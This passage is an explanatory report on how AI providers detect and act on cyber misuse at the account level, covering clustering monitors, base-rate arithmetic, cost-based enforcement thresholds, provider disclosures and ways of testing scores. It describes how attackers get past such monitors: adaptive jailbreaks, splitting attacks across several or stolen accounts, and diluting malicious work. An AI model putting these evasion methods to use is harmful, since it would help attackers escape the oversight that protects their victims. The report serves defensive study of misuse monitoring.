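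In their experiment, each monitor could refuse at most 1% of the benign requests that asked for the same functions as the attack, and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, their adaptation of the clustering monitor blocked nothing. A method given the exact function each request would supply could stop every attack, but only by refusing about 22% of the matching benign requests. A reference method given the identity of whoever was combining the answers stopped every attack without refusing any benign requests.

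The experiment is deliberately hard, since few customers of a real service ask for a function that happens to belong to an attack. Brown and colleagues' monitor can still succeed, but only when attack fragments resemble one another more than they resemble innocent work.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a reimplementation of the monitor stopped standard repeated jailbreak attacks, but that adaptive attackers could get past it and could also make it block innocent users. Isak and Dressman's detector works on one user ID at a time. They left the problem of attackers who use several accounts to future work, and suggested that IP addresses might link those accounts.

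Sun and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity checks and payment records, and making new identities expensive. A simple fee would have a limited effect. At an invented price of $50 per account, the campaign with 100 accounts would cost an extra $5,000. An extortion group could probably afford that, but a student might not. Attackers using stolen accounts would avoid the fee. Identity checks are harder to pass in bulk, and they let the provider link accounts registered to the same person or company.

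## From a high score to a decision about an account

Once an account's score crosses the threshold, the provider has to decide what to do about the account. Misuse is so rare that even a good test flags mostly innocent accounts.

Suppose that 100 of a provider's ten million accounts misuse the service. An account score flags 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts over their lifetimes. A second review then confirms 90% of the flagged misusers and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged innocent accounts.

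| Illustrative stage | Misusers | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the account score | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

If the provider banned everyone with a high score, it would ban about 111 innocent customers for each misuser. The second review reduces that to just over one, but misses nine more misusers. The score provides 6.8 nats of evidence (a likelihood ratio of 900) and the review provides 4.5 (a ratio of 90). The total is 11.3 nats, just short of the 11.5 needed for even odds that an account belongs to a misuser.

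Axelsson (2000) worked through the same problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are real. Recall matters much less. With one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary records, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

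Axelsson also cited studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the illustrative example, a reviewer would go through about 112 high-scoring accounts for each misuser. The reviewer could easily start clearing them all by habit, so the 90% recall assumed for the second review may be hard to achieve with people alone.

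### Why the second review needs new information

A second review that only repeats the first calculation will flag all 10,000 innocent accounts again. Giving the same requests to another classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

Tests on ordinary customers can understate how often a classifier will wrongly confirm flagged accounts as misusers. It might wrongly confirm only 1% of ordinary customers, but many of the innocent accounts that the score flags belong to penetration testers or to developers who spent a week debugging a crash. If the classifier wrongly confirms half of the flagged innocent accounts, the provider ends up with 81 misusers and 5,000 innocent accounts, a precision of 1.6%. The provider therefore has to measure the classifier's false alarm rate on innocent accounts that the score has already flagged.

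If the first stage kept only numbers, the text of the requests adds new information. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to use it, in which a model summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries together for harmful cyber use that appears only at the account level. Anthropic also compares its data with outside sources, such as industry reports on attackers. A match with a server from a known intrusion could be much stronger evidence of misuse than another hundred requests marked amber. The provider can also ask the customer for proof of permission to test a system. When customers run the review themselves, they may already have that proof.

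### A threshold from costs

How much evidence is enough depends on what the provider plans to do with it. Let p be the probability that the account is misusing the service, H the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and C the harm the measure would do to an innocent customer. The measure is worth taking when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, in terms of odds, when p / (1 − p) > C / H. If a share π of all accounts misuses the service, the account's log-likelihood ratio has to exceed

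ln[(1 − π) / π] + ln(C / H)

With one misuser in 100,000 accounts, the first term is 11.5 nats. The second term lowers the threshold for measures that have few drawbacks and prevent a lot of harm, and raises it for measures that have serious drawbacks and prevent little.

The next table uses invented amounts for a provider that adds measures one at a time. Each row shows only what that measure adds to those above it.

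| Illustrative measure | Extra harm prevented if misusing | Extra cost if innocent | Probability needed | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated review | $10,000 | $1 | 0.01% | 2.3 nats |
| Friction, such as slower service or a weaker model | $20,000 | $20 | 0.1% | 4.6 nats |
| Identity check | $20,000 | $200 | 1% | 6.9 nats |
| Temporary suspension | $30,000 | $3,000 | 9% | 9.2 nats |
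| Ban | $10,000 | $90,000 | 90% | 13.7 nats |

A ban needs much more evidence than a suspension, both because it hurts an innocent customer more and because the suspension has already stopped most of the harm. In the two-stage example, a high score alone means a 0.9% probability of misuse, which justifies a closer review and some friction, but not quite an identity check. After the second review, the probability is 45%, which justifies a suspension but not a ban.

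These thresholds are only as accurate as the amounts used to calculate them. A ban prevents little if the attacker can open another account the same day. If the misuse probably comes from someone who stole the account's key, replacing the key stops it with little disruption to the owner, so it needs less evidence than a suspension. The formula also ignores fairness. At the 9% threshold, the provider suspends ten innocent customers for each misuser, and it might reasonably refuse to do that regardless of the formula's result.

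The scores in the table are plain sums of calibrated log-likelihood ratios. A CUSUM total isn't directly comparable, because it counts only the most suspicious recent stretch of an account's history. A provider that uses CUSUM would have to estimate how often accounts at each CUSUM level turn out to be misusing the service.

A provider also has to decide when to act, since waiting brings more evidence but gives an attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) calculates how long to wait after an intrusion signal before acting. The optimal rule is hard to apply in many situations, so the researchers also derived a simpler, short-sighted one. In their simulations, it did better than "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals, such as banning an account after three flags.

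### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The figures below come from its Transparency Hub as of January 2026 and from the August 2025 and February 2025 editions.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

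Figures for 2026 don't seem to be public. The totals cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't measure how well Anthropic detects cyber misuse.

They don't give the rate of wrongful bans either. In the second half of 2025, appeals equaled 3.6% of bans, and Anthropic reversed the ban in 3.3% of those appeals. If it decided every appeal correctly and nobody else was wrongly banned, about 1,700 bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 47,000 were. The true number is probably in between, because innocent customers have more reason to appeal, but some won't, and Anthropic may wrongly reject some appeals.

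OpenAI discloses more about its procedure but not its numbers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Depending on the product and the circumstances, the company may then:

- monitor the account more closely;
- block more of its requests;
- ask the user to apply for trusted access;
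- restrict advanced cyber capabilities;
- suspend or ban the account, if the concern is serious enough.

This resembles a set of cost-based thresholds, but OpenAI's section on enforcement doesn't give the thresholds or the number of accounts that reach them. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". It wrote in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 that it also assesses the user's apparent intent.

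By September, account risk also affected how the model behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explicitly covers harmful workflows that a user assembles from permissible steps across sessions and accounts. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, including most dual-use work it would normally allow, and monitors read more context. A wrongly flagged customer may therefore keep the account but lose much of its usefulness for security work.

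Some flags are wrong. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an article on a personal blog, refers to dozens of complaints about false positives from users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, the system may reroute all the account's requests until the user goes through the trusted access program or the restriction ends. The complaints can't establish a false alarm rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users were wrongly flagged and didn't report it.

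*Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, warns that the company's system may occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI may also temporarily limit API access during a review, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. An hour's pause may not matter to a hobbyist but may seriously harm a company in the middle of an incident, so the right threshold for the same measure can differ between customers.

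### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

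| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and the risk of the interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Safety classifier scores and investigators' view of actual or possible consequences |

Claude graded each account's technical skill from its prompts and tool use. Interfaces that allow automated actions, such as the API and Claude Code, scored highest.

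Risk formulas in security often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. For example, an account used to build working malware still gets a substantial score even if it has no known victim. The disadvantage, they explain, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

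The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers increasingly use AI inside networks they have already broken into, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could even explain the whole rise. In an invented example, half of all misusers are low risk and half are higher risk in both periods. If Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk group in both periods, but went from catching 20% of the higher-risk group to catching 51%, the higher-risk share of banned accounts would rise from a third to 56% without any change in what attackers do.

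The study includes only accounts Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show what share of misusers the company catches. It also can't provide a false alarm rate, because it scored no innocent accounts. A score of 60 therefore doesn't translate into a probability of misuse.

A severity score like this one could still help with the other half of the cost formula. It gives some idea of H, while an account score estimates p. The two can differ a lot. The 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (0.27). The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others). The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. A provider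 that ranked its review queue by the number of suspicious techniques could therefore review some of the most dangerous accounts late.

### Testing an account score

Before using a score, a provider can test it by replaying past traffic. The provider calibrates the score on earlier months, fixes the threshold, and then scores later requests from other accounts in their original order. At each point, the score may use only information the provider would have had at the time.

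Replaying traffic gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate even without labels, because almost every account is innocent. Suppose a provider replays 30 days of traffic from a million accounts, or about 82,000 account-years, and gets 164 alarms. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, about ten of the million do. Even if the score caught all of them, at least 154 alarms would be false. The rate is therefore between 1.9 and 2.0 false alarms per 1,000 account-years.

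Some customers can have a much higher alarm rate than the average. If testers own 1% of these accounts and set off 120 of the alarms, their rate is about 146 alarms per 1,000 account-years, compared with about 0.5 for everyone else. A 30-day replay can't test a score with a half-life of a year unless the provider starts each account with the score it had built up before the replay.

OpenAI uses a form of replay to predict how a new model will behave. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted how many replies broke its rules. It checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies. The resulting rates of rule-breaking typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. A provider could similarly check replayed account scores by comparing the alarms they predict for an existing system with the alarms that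 system gave. But rewriting only the last reply leaves out how the user would have responded, which matters more for accounts because one refusal can change many later requests.

The provider has to plant attacks to measure recall. It can insert split workflows into copies of real account histories, which makes it easy to vary the attack fraction, the speed and the type of account. It can also have its own testers run campaigns against practice systems through live accounts, without telling the reviewers. This is slower, but it tests the whole process, including whether a tired reviewer clears the account.

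If the provider catches 45 of 50 planted campaigns, its recall on such campaigns is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. Recall on real attacks could be much lower if attackers write less obvious requests than the testers do. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test set of real and synthetic cases. OpenAI measured this recall per example rather than per account, and doesn't give a false alarm rate alongside it.

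For each planted campaign, the provider should record the detection delay in both requests and days, along with the harm the attacker could have done before the alarm. An average delay that leaves out missed campaigns makes a test look faster when it misses the hardest ones. The provider can learn more from the share of campaigns caught within 100, 500 and 1,000 requests, and the share caught before the attack reached its goal.

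### Misuse that never enters the data

Planted attacks are necessary because real data has labels only for the misuse that somebody found. If a provider calculates recall from its own bans, the score may appear to catch nearly all known misusers because the provider used that score to find them. A new classifier trained on those bans will also tend to find more misuse of the same kind.

Cases discovered without the score give a better estimate of recall. Suppose victims and other companies report 20 misusing accounts, and the score had already flagged eight of them. The estimated recall is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. This assumes that the reports are independent of the score. Large and careless campaigns are probably easier for outsiders to notice and for the score to flag, so the true recall may be lower.

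Random audits avoid this bias if the provider records each account's chance of selection. If it audits 1% of accounts with moderately high scores, each misuser it finds represents about 100 misusers in that group. Audits of low-scoring accounts will find very few misusers, so the estimate for well-hidden attacks will remain poor.

Reviewers can also make the labels less reliable. If they see the score before they decide, they may confirm misuse because the score is high, and the resulting ban then counts as evidence that the score works. A provider can hide the score from reviewers and include some low-scoring accounts among the accounts they review. It should also correct its records after a successful appeal.

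Undetected misusers in the supposedly innocent data distort the score less. In the illustrative example, a red mark appears on one in a million ordinary requests and 5% of attack requests. If one account in 100,000 is an undetected misuser with an attack fraction of 20%, the apparent red-mark rate for innocent accounts rises by only about 10%, which lowers the weight of a red mark by 0.1 nats.

### When enforcement changes the evidence

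A ban ends an account's history, so the provider never learns how long the misuse would have continued or whether the customer would have returned to ordinary work. Milder measures, such as refusals, change the history that follows. A developer who gets a refusal may rephrase the request five times, and each attempt may add another amber mark. An attacker may respond by diluting the work further or moving it to new accounts.

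Closer monitoring can also increase the score that triggered it. If a high score moves an account to a more sensitive classifier and the provider keeps the old baseline, the account's CUSUM total may start to rise even if the account is innocent, just as it could after a classifier update. The provider can avoid this by calibrating the sensitive classifier separately or by continuing to use the original classifier for the account score.

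Successful enforcement can make the system look worse. If half of the 100 misusers in the earlier example give up, the same two-stage process catches about 40 misusers and still wrongly confirms about 100 innocent accounts. Its precision falls from 45% to 29%, although neither test has changed. A rise in bans is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more misuse, better detection or more mistakes.

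The provider can first test a new score by recording its alarms without acting on them, while existing safeguards continue to work. It can then test mild measures by adding an identity check for a random half of the accounts with moderately high scores and comparing how both groups behave afterwards. It can't ethically leave a random half of accounts alone when it has good reason to believe they are attacking someone, so the effect of suspensions and bans will remain harder to measure.
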